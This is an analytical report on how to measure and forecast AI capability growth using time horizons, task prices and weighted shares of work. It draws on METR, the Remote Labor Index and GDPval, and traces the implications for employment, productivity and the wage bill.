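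METR left video benchmarks out of its main comparison because the link between video length and accuracy was too weak. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its time horizon would be over 1,000 minutes. However, a person may not need to watch the whole video to answer a question, because they can skip to the relevant scene. The results are therefore better evidence against substituting video length for human time than against using human time to predict AI success.

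*Think Fast* (2026), which estimates horizons for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, gives more support to task length as a predictor. A model's horizons on individual benchmarks mostly lie within a factor of ten of its overall horizon. That margin is wide, since a model with an overall horizon of one hour could have a horizon of anywhere from 6 minutes to 10 hours on a given benchmark. The comparison also leaves out benchmarks where a model's score barely varies with task length, which are the cases where a horizon would work worst.

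The average length of a benchmark's tasks doesn't reliably show how hard the benchmark is for AI. Brand and Burnham list three benchmarks of professional work whose tasks take humans an average of 29, 7 and 2 hours. The best AI scores in February 2026 were 4% on the 29-hour benchmark, 74% on the 7-hour one and 30% on the 2-hour one. The 2-hour tasks were harder for AI than the 7-hour ones partly because their designers set out to make them hard for models. Different grading rules may also explain some of the gap.

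### Four requirements for a forecasting attribute

A task attribute is useful for forecasting if it can be measured before AI can do the task, makes sense to people who don't know the benchmark, follows a stable trend over time, and explains most of what makes a task hard for AI.

Researchers can time short tasks well, but timing becomes expensive and unreliable as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of METR's 228 tasks have an expert's time estimate because the human timings were missing or invalid. Skilled people may also be reluctant to spend days on a task without the AI tools they normally use. To avoid the expense of a new timing study for each benchmark, *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human times from the results of AI models. But a time derived from AI results can't be independent evidence that time predicts those results.

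How well task length predicts success also depends on who is timed. Kwa and colleagues tested models on a few issues from METR's own code. The contractors' times were roughly consistent with the models' results, but the maintainers' much shorter times made the tasks look easier than they were for the models. One issue, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes, but models failed it in all 30 attempts.

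Prices can be easier to obtain than times for very long tasks, because clients regularly agree on a price for three-month projects that would be too expensive for researchers to time. But most work is done by salaried employees, whose individual tasks have no price. Researchers then have to multiply hours by a wage, so they still have to measure the hours.

Hours are also easier to interpret than dollars. An hour of a given kind of work means roughly the same in China and the United States, but a dollar buys different amounts of that work in each country, as the gap in pay between OfficeVal and GDPval shows. The value of a dollar also changes from year to year.

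Task length has the better record on stability, since METR's horizons for software have grown fairly steadily since 2019 and no comparable series exists for dollar horizons. AI can also change the price of a task. If AI makes transcription cheap, a test using current prices would count transcription as evidence that cheap tasks are easy for AI, even though AI's success caused the low price. Using prices from before AI could do the work would avoid this problem.

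Neither task length nor task price is enough to predict AI success. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length. On the Remote Labor Index, length explains almost none of the variation in AI success. METR found no significant correlation between the price range of the freelance jobs in SWE-Lancer and o1's success on them.

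Recording several attributes for each task would explain more, but it would make a forecast harder to check. People have a rough idea of how many tasks in an office take two hours, but not of how many of those are also messy, well paid and dependent on a changing environment. A formula with many attributes can also fit past results closely but predict new ones badly.

### What pay might add

Human completion time doesn't account for the training that makes an expert's hour more expensive than a novice's. If tasks that require such training are also harder for AI, then considering pay as well as task length should better predict whether AI succeeds.

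Average success rates from Mertens and colleagues hint at this. The table lists them beside the median wages of the GDPval occupations in the same four fields.

| Job family | Hourly wage | Average task length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | $72 | 10.1 hours | 49.8% |
| Computer and mathematical | $64 | 20.2 hours | 55.6% |
| Architecture and engineering | $49 | 21.3 hours | 55.1% |
| Personal care and service | $17 | 2.9 hours | 65.5% |

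Models do worse on legal tasks than on engineering tasks, even though legal tasks are half as long, which is what we would expect if pay matters in addition to length. But four job families are too few to establish a pattern, and others don't fit it. For example, models succeed on 64.9% of tasks from healthcare practitioners and technicians, a group that includes doctors, and on almost the same share of personal care tasks.

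Pay is probably also a misleading predictor, because wages are high partly when few people have a skill, and a skill that is scarce among people can be easy for AI. In METR's tests on its own code, contractors often didn't know the tools involved, while models did. The models struggled with the wider context of the project, which the maintainers had learned on the job. Conversely, almost anyone can recognise and click a button on a screen, and few employers pay extra for it, but difficulty with this caused most of the failures on OSWorld.

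### A regression that would separate length from pay

A task's price is its length times its price per hour, so the logarithm of the price is the sum of the logarithms of the other two. This makes it possible to test length and price in a single regression on results for individual tasks:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(hours) − c × log₂(price per hour)

Each model gets its own starting level a. The estimates of b and c then show which attribute orders the tasks better.

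| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| b above zero, c about zero | Length is enough, and pay adds nothing |
| b and c equal and above zero | Price orders the tasks, and a dollar horizon is the right summary |
| b above zero, c above zero but smaller | Both matter, so better-paid work has a shorter time horizon |
| b above zero, c below zero | Better-paid work of the same length is easier for AI |
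| b about zero | A time horizon is not meaningful for these tasks |

If, for illustration, b were 0.6 and c were 0.3, a model with a two-hour horizon on $20-an-hour work would have a one-hour horizon on $80-an-hour work. Reporting a single horizon for both would overstate what the model can do on the higher-paid work.

The regression should compare tasks within the same field as well as across fields, because differences between fields such as coding and music could otherwise mask an effect of length or be mistaken for one. It should also predict results for tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian do this for length by holding out whole families of similar tasks, so that a model's result on one crossword can't be used to predict its result on another. Testing more models on the same tasks would add little, because the number of different tasks limits how well anyone can separate the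 effect of length from that of pay.

GDPval's dollar values aren't suitable for this comparison because they use only one wage for each of 44 occupations. Anyone with the task scores for OfficeVal could regress them on its public times and prices. But most of the prices are expert estimates that take complexity into account, so price might predict success only because it includes a guess at difficulty. The roughly 20 tasks with prices based on past outsourcing avoid this problem but are too few for a reliable answer.

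The Remote Labor Index suits the test better because most of its prices are what the professionals earned. The organisations that run it could publish b and c for each new model without releasing the private projects.

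## How fast progress appears in hours and in dollars

Time horizons and shares of hours or dollars need separate treatment because a horizon can keep doubling indefinitely, while a share can't rise above 100%. Measuring a horizon in dollars instead of hours changes the apparent speed of progress only if hourly pay varies between tasks. How fast a share appears to grow depends on which tasks AI systems learn to do first.

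### From a time horizon to a dollar horizon

At a fixed hourly wage r, a time horizon of h hours is a dollar horizon of r × h. Doubling one doubles the other, so they have the same doubling time.

In practice, hourly pay may change with the length of a task. Long projects may go to senior people who charge more, or buyers may get a discount for a large order. A simple way to describe either pattern is to make the hourly rate proportional to a power of the task's length t, with r₁ as the rate for a one-hour task:

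rate = r₁ × t^b

price = t × rate = r₁ × t^(1+b)

Replacing t with the time horizon h gives the dollar horizon D. In logarithms,

log₂ D = log₂ r₁ + (1 + b) × log₂ h

If the time horizon h doubles every d days, log₂ h rises by 1 and log₂ D by 1 + b in that time, so the dollar horizon D doubles every d / (1 + b) days. The table applies this to a time horizon that doubles every 120 days and so grows eightfold in 360 days.

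| b | Change in hourly rate when length doubles | Doubling time in dollars | A $100 horizon after 360 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +19% | 96 days | $1,345 |
| 0 | none | 120 days | $800 |
| −0.25 | −16% | 160 days | $476 |

The means and medians that Mazeika and colleagues report for the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects put an upper limit on b. If lengths and prices are both log-normal, these figures imply that the standard deviation of log price is about 1.12 times that of log length. The best-fitting value of 1 + b is this ratio times the correlation between the two logarithms, so b is at most 0.12. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be about −0.11. Similar arithmetic for OfficeVal's office tasks gives an upper limit of 0.47, with b negative if the correlation is below 0.68. These summary figures don't show whether b is positive, but OfficeVal's times and prices are public,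 so anyone could estimate b for those tasks.

### When tasks of the same length have different prices

The conversion assumes that all tasks of the same length pay the same hourly rate. Suppose that half of the tasks of every length pay $20 an hour and half pay $80, and that an AI does every task up to two hours long and none that are longer. It does all the tasks priced below $40 and none priced above $160. Between those prices, it does the $80-an-hour tasks and fails the $20-an-hour ones. If both kinds are equally common at each price, its success rate is 50% at every price between $40 and $160, so its two-hour time horizon doesn't correspond to a single dollar horizon.

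Scatter can also change the doubling time. Expensive tasks are expensive partly because they are long and partly because they pay well, so tasks that cost twice as much are usually less than twice as long on average. To find tasks that are twice as long on average, one has to more than double the price. If AI success depends only on length, and lengths and prices are jointly log-normal with a correlation of ρ between their logarithms, then

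doubling time in dollars = d × ρ² / (1 + b)

With b = 0 and ρ = 0.8, a 120-day doubling time in hours becomes 77 days in dollars, even though pay doesn't rise with task length on average. If success depended only on price, the simpler formula would still hold despite the scatter. Converting a trend from hours to dollars therefore requires knowing whether length or price makes tasks hard for AI, and there is little evidence on this.

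Nobody appears to have published a trend in dollar horizons. Measuring one would require a benchmark on which success falls as task price rises, and results on that benchmark for several generations of models.

### METR's doubling times

The trend in hours is uncertain, mainly because it depends on the starting year. The table shows the estimate by Kwa and colleagues for models released up to early 2025, then METR's estimates from January 2026. The last column is calculated from the doubling times.

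| Models released | Task suite | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | original | 207 days | 166–240 | 3.4-fold |
| 2019 to late 2025 | original | 196 days | 162–223 | 3.6-fold |
| 2019 to late 2025 | updated for models since 2023 | 197 days | not given | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 to late 2025 | original | 165 days | 129–211 | 4.6-fold |
| 2023 to late 2025 | updated | 131 days | 107–161 | 6.9-fold |
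| 2024 to late 2025 | original | 109 days | not given | 10-fold |
| 2024 to late 2025 | updated | 89 days | not given | 17-fold |

With the updated suite, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 more than halves the doubling time. Raising b from −0.25 to 0.25 would have a smaller effect, so forecasters need to choose the starting year at least as carefully as the unit.

The choice of tasks also affects how fast progress appears. METR's update raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, which lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Because horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

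METR corrected a fitting mistake in March, after it had published these doubling times, according to its tracker, last updated in May 2026. The effect on Claude Opus 4.5 was modest. METR's January table gave the model a horizon of 320 minutes (5.3 hours), while Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, gives about 4.9 hours.

The trend can be about right even when individual horizons are far off. Kwa and colleagues point out that an unusually easy or hard sample of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction, which moves the trend line up or down more than it changes its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic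 error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

That reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short relative to those for easy ones, and the true doubling time is shorter than the estimate. Stronger people also tend to charge more per hour. A dollar horizon would then partly offset the error if it priced each person's hours at their own rate, which would make b positive, but not if it used one wage for everybody.

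Errors in human times that vary with task length distort the trend in the same way as pay that varies with length. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. One possible reason is that the SWE-bench annotators underestimated how long the easiest tasks take, which would stretch the time scale and shorten the measured doubling time. To explain the whole gap, their estimates would have to rise with roughly the square of the true time, so other differences between the two sets of tasks probably contribute.

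### The latest readings

METR warns that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228-task suite. Only 31 of those tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of the 31. When a model succeeds at nearly all of the tasks, a small change in its results can move its measured horizon by many hours.

In November 2026, METR extended its tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence from these tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and warn in their full title that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. It gives a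 doubling time of four months for METR's original chart, close to the 131 days in the table.

Progress is harder to express as a trend on tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The best recent models still reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades show improvement, but a doubling time can't be calculated from them because nobody knows how many hours or dollars separate one grade from the next.

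Figures from inside AI companies suggest slower progress on everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of its researchers' tasks that agents complete on their own. Between March and October, the estimated share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's through the midpoints of these two bands gives rough time horizons. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, but the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

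The 80% figures are extrapolated to well below the shortest tasks in the two bands, but they fit Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. After adjusting for flawed tasks, he estimates OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes and says it has grown far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. On METR's own tasks, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at both success rates, 207 days at 50% and 204 at 80%. Part of the difference could come from the mix of work. If researchers hand over harder jobs as they come to trust the agents, success rates will understate the improvement.

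### Shares depend on the order of progress

The earlier examples of bookkeeping, a software fix and a contract review show how the same progress can look different as a share of hours and as a share of dollars. Suppose each of three successive models can do one more of these tasks than the model before it.

| Model | Newly solved task | Share of hours | Gain | Share of dollars | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
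| First | Bookkeeping | 62.5% | 62.5 points | 38.5% | 38.5 points |
| Second | Software fix | 87.5% | 25.0 points | 69.2% | 30.8 points |
| Third | Contract review | 100% | 12.5 points | 100% | 30.8 points |

Progress slows sharply when measured in hours, with each gain at most half the previous one, but is fairly steady when measured in dollars. If the models had learned the tasks in the opposite order, the gains by hours would have been 12.5, 25.0 and 62.5 points, and progress would have seemed to accelerate. The dollar gains would still have been about even, because the three tasks cost similar amounts.

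Even when an AI's horizon grows steadily, the shares of tasks and of hours it can do can also rise at different times. Suppose an AI can do every task up to its horizon and nothing longer. If task lengths are log-normal, it can do half of the tasks once its horizon reaches the median length, but it can't do half of the hours until its horizon reaches the square of the mean length divided by the median. Using the mean and median of GDPval's full set, these horizons are 4 hours and 18.6 hours. If the horizon doubles every 120 days, it takes about nine months to grow from the first to the second. Someone counting tasks would therefore date the halfway point about nine months earlier than someone counting hours, even if they agreed on what the AI can do.

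### The rise on the Remote Labor Index

The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% at the index's launch in October 2025 to 15.8% about eight months later. According to the Center for AI Safety, the best rate before the latest three models was 4.2% (Claude Opus 4.6). Those three models scored 6.3% (GPT-5.5), 8.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) and 15.8% (Claude Fable 5).

Some of this increase comes from a better setup. According to Scale Labs, agents in 2025 worked through either a command line or a computer's screen. The latest models used both on a desktop with over 30 professional applications, with up to 24 hours per project and a powerful GPU when needed. A separate "critic" agent reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The budget per project was also higher, especially for Fable 5, whose text costs more to generate.

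The center says the critic improved results but doesn't say by how much. The increase from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects changes in both the models and the setup. It is a reasonable way to track what clients can get from AI, but it can't show how much the models alone improved. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 is a fairer comparison of models, since both had the same budget and similar tools. Fable 5's lead is harder to interpret because it had a larger budget.

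Measuring progress also requires keeping the same grader. The center tried an automated judge that it had calibrated on four earlier models, whose combined success rate was about 3%. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. Switching to the judge would have made the success rate appear to grow roughly sixfold, when by human grading it about doubled.

Even if the setup had stayed constant, the percentages would give only an imprecise growth rate. A rise from 6 to 38 projects is a little over sixfold, or a doubling every three months. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 2.7-fold to 15-fold, which corresponds to doubling times of roughly two to five and a half months. The pace also can't last, because from Anthropic's November figure of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, the index could double only 1.3 more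 times before reaching 100%.

### From completed projects to dollars

The total price of the completed projects is their number times their average price, so its growth depends on how much both have changed. The published results for 2026 give only the number of completed projects.

Manus, the best agent in 2025, completed projects worth $1,720, an average of $287 each. The table shows how that total could have changed by the time Fable 5 completed 38 projects.

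| Projects Fable 5 completed | Total price | Growth since Manus |
|---|---|---|
| All from the cheaper half | at most $7,600 | at most 4.4-fold |
| Same average price as Manus's | about $10,900 | 6.3-fold |
| Average price of the whole set | about $22,800 | 13-fold |
| Including the most expensive project | at least $22,500 | at least 13-fold |

The count grew 6.3-fold in every row. A chart of dollars could show no change for months and then jump by more than 15 percentage points when an agent completes the $22,500 project.

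Neither series measures growth in what AI earns, which would also depend on how many clients want such work and what they would pay an AI to do it.

### How the units change

General inflation has little effect on a fast trend. If all prices rise by 3% a year, a dollar horizon that doubles every 120 days at constant prices doubles every 118 days at current prices. The same inflation would affect a slow trend more, shortening a five-year doubling time to about four years.

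Shares change when raises differ between occupations, but not when all pay or prices rise by the same percentage. If the lawyer in the three-task example gets a 20% raise, the second model's share of the dollars falls from 69.2% to 65.2%. Adjusting for consumer price inflation wouldn't remove this change. Dividing each price by the current wage for that kind of work would remove the effect of pay, but if the prices were calculated from hours and wages, the result is just the hours.

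AI can cause much larger changes by making the work it can do cheaper, as in the example of the consultants' pay, and this can also distort the trend over successive models. Suppose the three tasks' market prices start out equal to their labour costs, and competition then cuts prices by 80% for the two tasks the second model can do. The bookkeeping now costs $50 and the software fix $40, while the contract review still costs $200. The second model's share of the dollars falls from 69.2% to 31.0%. When the third model adds contract review, the measured gain is 69 points instead of 31. If progress is measured at current prices, AI could seem to make little of it for as long as each success makes the work cheaper.

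Using the old prices avoids this illusion, but it overstates what the work is now worth. A company that could buy the bookkeeping for $50 doesn't save $250 by having an AI do it.

The hours a task takes also change once workers use AI. If a worker with AI finishes an eight-hour job in four, the job's weight halves in a study that uses current working times. A horizon measured in AI-assisted hours would also grow more slowly than one measured in unaided hours. For example, if the horizon in unaided hours doubles every 120 days while AI doubles workers' speed every 360 days, the horizon in AI-assisted hours doubles every 180 days.

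Working times may also become hard to define. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates measures of time per task. If a developer supervises three tasks over the same three hours, each takes three hours by the clock but perhaps one hour of attention. Timing people who work without AI avoids the problem, but fewer and fewer people work that way.

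### Fixed and renewed baskets

The usual way to keep a unit constant is to use a fixed basket of tasks, with the same hours and prices every time. Inflation, cheaper transcription and faster workers then can't change the score. Over time, however, the prices stop matching the market, the tasks stop matching what people do at work, and the best models eventually solve nearly all the tasks.

Renewing the basket keeps it relevant, but the new tasks can then change the score. This problem is extreme in OpenAI's internal figures because its researchers bring new work every month. It was milder in METR's update of its suite.

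A compromise is to keep each basket fixed for about a year, then link the old and new series by testing some of the same models on both baskets. METR's results show how much the link can depend on the choice of model. Moving to the new suite multiplied GPT-5's estimated horizon by 1.55 and that of one GPT-4 version by 0.43. Joining the series at one of these models instead of the other would shift all later horizons by a factor of 3.6, or about eight months of progress at METR's 131-day doubling time. Linking through several models is safer, provided that researchers test them before developers withdraw them. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the older ones were no longer available.

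## Which measure suits which forecasting question

Time horizons, shares of hours and shares of dollars suit different questions about the future, so forecasters should settle on the question before choosing a measure. Most forecasts also need information that no benchmark contains, such as how many people do a job or what it costs to check the AI's work.

### When AI can carry out long projects alone

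The time horizon suits questions about whole projects, such as three months of research, better than a weighted share does, because it refers to the length of a single piece of work. An AI that did every task of up to two hours might cover most of a laboratory's working hours and still be unable to finish one long project. The trend in the time horizon also gives a rough date for when AI could complete such a project. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, which is about five doublings from a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the limit of what METR's 228 tasks can reliably measure. At METR's 131-day doubling time, five doublings take about 21 months.

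Reaching an 80% chance of success would take longer. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it is for a typical model on METR's software tasks, it would reach 500 hours 2.3 doublings, or ten months, after the 50% horizon does.

Both dates assume that human time keeps tracking difficulty at lengths far beyond most of the tasks METR has tested. A three-month project may require abilities that a one-day task rarely tests, such as noticing in week six that the original question was the wrong one. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on METR's measure, raises a more basic doubt about whether every kind of difficulty, including that of discovering the laws of electromagnetism, can sensibly be expressed in one unit of time. Most physicists would never have discovered those laws, however long they worked, so the task has no typical completion time. The essay accepts that horizons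 may still track progress on particular capabilities.

Time horizons can mislead even for ordinary office work. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026), a researcher gave AI agents three tasks from the organisation's work and forecast when AI would succeed on the first try.

| Task | Time a person needs | Result in February 2026 | Date of a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for a complex economic model | several days | worked, but with wrong results and missing features | late 2027 |
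| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | not given | so many small errors that rewriting was easier | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article into two publishing systems | about 2 hours | copied the main text into one system but made up the footnotes | mid-2028 |

The researcher expects AI to manage the two-hour copying job later than the website, which takes a person several days. These are one person's guesses, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the test. But they show why a time horizon measured on software tasks can't predict when AI will complete a project that includes clicking through unfamiliar web pages. A forecast for research should use a horizon measured on research tasks and account for the project's hardest part as well as its total length.

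### How many working hours and jobs AI affects

Time weights suit the question of how much current work AI could do, provided that the weights come from the hours people work in each occupation and not from a benchmark's mix of tasks. The result does not measure how many people will lose their jobs.

Suppose AI takes over 40% of the hours needed for each order at a firm with 1,000 employees. If the number of orders stays the same, the firm needs only 600 people. If lower prices bring in 50% more orders, it needs 900, and if orders rise by two thirds, it needs all 1,000. In each case AI does the same share of the work. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, cites work by Acemoglu and Restrepo that describes how automation displaces workers from some tasks, while higher productivity can increase the demand for labour. The net effect depends on which of these forces is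 stronger.

The order of tasks within a job also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A person has to check the output of a single AI step, but if AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one. In an invented example, a job has six one-hour steps, AI can do three of them without error, and each check takes half an hour. If the three steps are consecutive, the worker spends three hours on the other steps and half an hour on one check, which saves 42% of the time. If no two are consecutive, the worker needs three checks and saves 25%. A plain exposure score would be 50% in both cases.

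Chaining works only if AI is reliable. If AI gets each step right half the time, a chain of three steps succeeds once in eight attempts. A worker who reruns the chain until the result passes would need eight checks on average, or four hours, to replace three hours of work. If AI got each step right 90% of the time, the checks would take about 41 minutes. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect some improvements in AI to have little effect until it is reliable enough to make longer chains worthwhile, after which firms may reorganise many steps at once. Employment could thus change little for long periods and then shift suddenly, even if the share of hours that AI can do rises steadily.

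Their data fit this account. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI carries out fewer steps where the exposed ones are more scattered. For the occupations in O\*NET, a language model had to supply the order of the steps, but the team found similar patterns in a set of business processes whose steps practitioners had put in order.

Workers can also move to tasks that AI can't do yet. An Epoch AI researcher gives the example of podcast interviews, for which staff prepare questions. Even if AI wrote better questions, the staff would still have to understand them and ask good follow-ups. According to the same article, AI had reached parity with experts on GDPval by early 2026, but its economic effects remained muted.

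To turn a share of hours into a forecast of job losses, researchers need data on adoption, demand and hiring. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that even after losses occur, changes in unemployment and benefit claims are difficult to attribute to something as diffuse as AI adoption. California EDD's *AI and the Labor Market*, a monthly tracker from the state's employment department, partly addresses this by sorting unemployment claims by how exposed each claimant's last job was to AI. A faster rise in claims from exposed jobs would be a warning sign, but a slump in the software industry could produce the same pattern. The tracker also misses people who don't claim benefits, and Equitable Growth links to a federal finding that most unemployed people in 2022 didn't apply for them. Federal wage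 records, which link workers to employers, could help show whether displaced workers find new jobs and what those jobs pay.

### How much output or the wage bill could change

For output, dollar weights are the natural starting point, because a 10% saving on a task matters more if the economy spends more on that task. Economists usually justify this with Hulten's theorem, which they use to estimate the effect of many small improvements:

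productivity gain ≈ Σ (task's share of total cost × proportional cost saving on the task)

*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) illustrates the theorem with a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending. If its productivity falls by 10%, total output falls by 2%. We can calculate this without knowing how the rest of the economy works because, for a small change, producers can make up the difference by buying more inputs at current prices.

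Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of this theorem to estimate how much AI will add over ten years to total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital.

| Step in the calculation | Figure |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% |
| Share of exposed tasks that firms can profitably automate within ten years | 23% |
| Share of all tasks affected (19.9% × 23%) | 4.6% |
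| Average saving in labour costs on these tasks | 27% |
| Average saving in total costs, since labour is only part of the cost | about 14.4% |
| Productivity gain over ten years (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

The 23% comes from research on computer vision, and the 27% is an average from experiments with writing and customer support. Acemoglu argues that such tasks are unusually easy for AI to learn, and when he allows for harder ones, his estimate drops below 0.53%.

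The result depends heavily on the inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) puts larger numbers into the same framework and gets a gain 30 times as large:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 19.9%

The first number is the same 19.9% of tasks, but without the reduction for tasks that aren't worth automating. Omitting that reduction alone makes the result more than four times as large. The second number is a 175.1% productivity boost, projected from experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, in which each year of progress in AI models reduced task times by 8%. The third is labour's share of costs.

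A 175% boost in output per hour is a cost saving of 64%, because workers who produce 2.75 times as much an hour spend 64% less time on each task. Using 64% in the formula instead of 175% lowers the gain from 19.9% to 7.2%. Even if AI did all the exposed work for free, the saving would be only 0.199 × 0.57, or 11.3% of current costs. Output could rise by more than that if the economy shifted toward the work that had become cheap, but Hulten's formula doesn't estimate such shifts.

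The distinction between a cost saving and a productivity boost hardly matters for small improvements, but for large ones it can matter more than anything else in the calculation. The table shows what happens when AI improves productivity on tasks that make up a fifth of all costs. The last two columns are exact results under different assumptions about the economy.

| Productivity on the affected tasks | Share × cost saving | Share × productivity rise | Output gain if cost shares stay constant | Output gain if every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions |
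|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 10% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Doubles | 10% | 20% | 14.9% | 11.1% |
| Rises tenfold | 18% | 180% | 58.5% | 22.0% |

When tasks must be done in fixed proportions, the ones AI can't do become bottlenecks. A firm that drafts building plans ten times as fast still has to inspect each site. If AI makes tasks that account for 20% of costs ten times as productive, their share falls to 2.4%, so a second tenfold improvement would raise output by only 2.2%. A forecaster who kept using the original 20% would expect the second improvement to raise output as much as the first. Current dollar weights therefore become less useful as AI improves and changes prices and cost shares.

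Bottlenecks have slowed growth before. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, estimate that such effects took 20 percentage points off US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014, as sectors with slow productivity growth came to account for more of total sales. In EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda*, they compare US electricity production with Walmart. Each has sales equal to about 3% of GDP, so under Hulten's theorem, a small shock to either has the same effect on total output. A large cut in electricity production would presumably do far more damage than a similar cut at Walmart, because many other businesses depend on electricity.

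The calculation can also be too low. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but sets aside the most important ones, such as faster research. It suggests that more computing-intensive research could double the rate of productivity growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites an argument by Jones that the research steps hardest to improve will limit what AI adds. But it also cites a growth model in which extremely fast growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. A dollar-weighted benchmark can't settle this dispute, because it values research tasks at researchers' pay and not at what their discoveries make possible.

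The wage bill needs a separate forecast because output and pay can move in opposite directions. If output rises by 10% but labour's share of income falls from 60% to 50%, total pay falls by about 8%. Estimates of exposed pay don't include such changes. Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts*, which introduces a jobs-risk index from Tufts University, estimates that occupations highly vulnerable to AI-driven job loss account for $757 billion of annual US income. The wage bill would fall by less than this if some of the workers kept their jobs or found new ones.

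The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) dashboard described in *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) starts from reported layoffs instead of AI capabilities. It estimates the lost wages per person in each state from the number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI and the average salary of the affected workers. The announcement cites more than 100,000 such cuts in the first half of 2026, as counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. If each of those jobs paid $90,000, CAIS's low-end figure for a software engineer, the lost salaries would total about $9 billion a year, or 0.3% of the roughly $3 trillion that workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn.

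This is a gross loss, because CAIS states that the dashboard leaves out re-employment, productivity gains and the jobs that AI creates. Re-employment alone makes a large difference. Someone who is out of work for six months and then takes a job at 90% of the old salary loses 55% of a year's pay in the first year and 10% in each later year, while the gross measure counts a loss of 100% every year.

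The count of job cuts may be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, perhaps because this sounds better to investors than falling sales. Other companies cut jobs because of AI without saying so, or stop hiring, which produces no layoffs to count. The dashboard therefore counts announced losses, and neither its trend nor its total can substitute for a forecast of the wage bill.

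### When buyers will switch to AI

A buyer compares what the AI costs with what a person costs for work of the same quality, so both costs have to be in one unit, normally dollars. METR's review of capability metrics defines human-relative cost in this way:

human-relative cost = cost for a person to reach a given score / cost for the AI to reach the same score

If a person would charge $300 for a report and an AI can produce an equally good one for $60, the human-relative cost is 5. This ratio can depend on the standard the buyer sets. The same AI might be 20 times cheaper than a person for a rough draft but more expensive for a report that needs no corrections. METR notes that the ratio is the same at every standard only if AI and human costs always differ by the same factor.

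When a task can only succeed or fail, the cost of using an AI includes its failed attempts. METR's review cites a measure called cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of one attempt by the chance of success. An AI that costs $10 an attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $40 per success. If paying a person to check each attempt adds $30, the cost per success rises to $160, and a freelancer who charges $120 is cheaper.

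Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons need to know whether AI costs are rising faster than the horizons. Toby Ord, a philosopher, raised this concern in December 2025, using a METR chart of the horizons that models reach with different budgets. He divided the cost by the horizon to get an hourly cost to compare with human wages. By his estimate, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks but $120 for two-hour tasks, about as much as a software engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour at its longest horizon. If costs kept growing faster than horizons, the first AI able to do a month's work might be too expensive to use, and buyers would switch to AI later than the horizon trend implies. Ord stressed that the data were limited and the prices for OpenAI's models were rough estimates.

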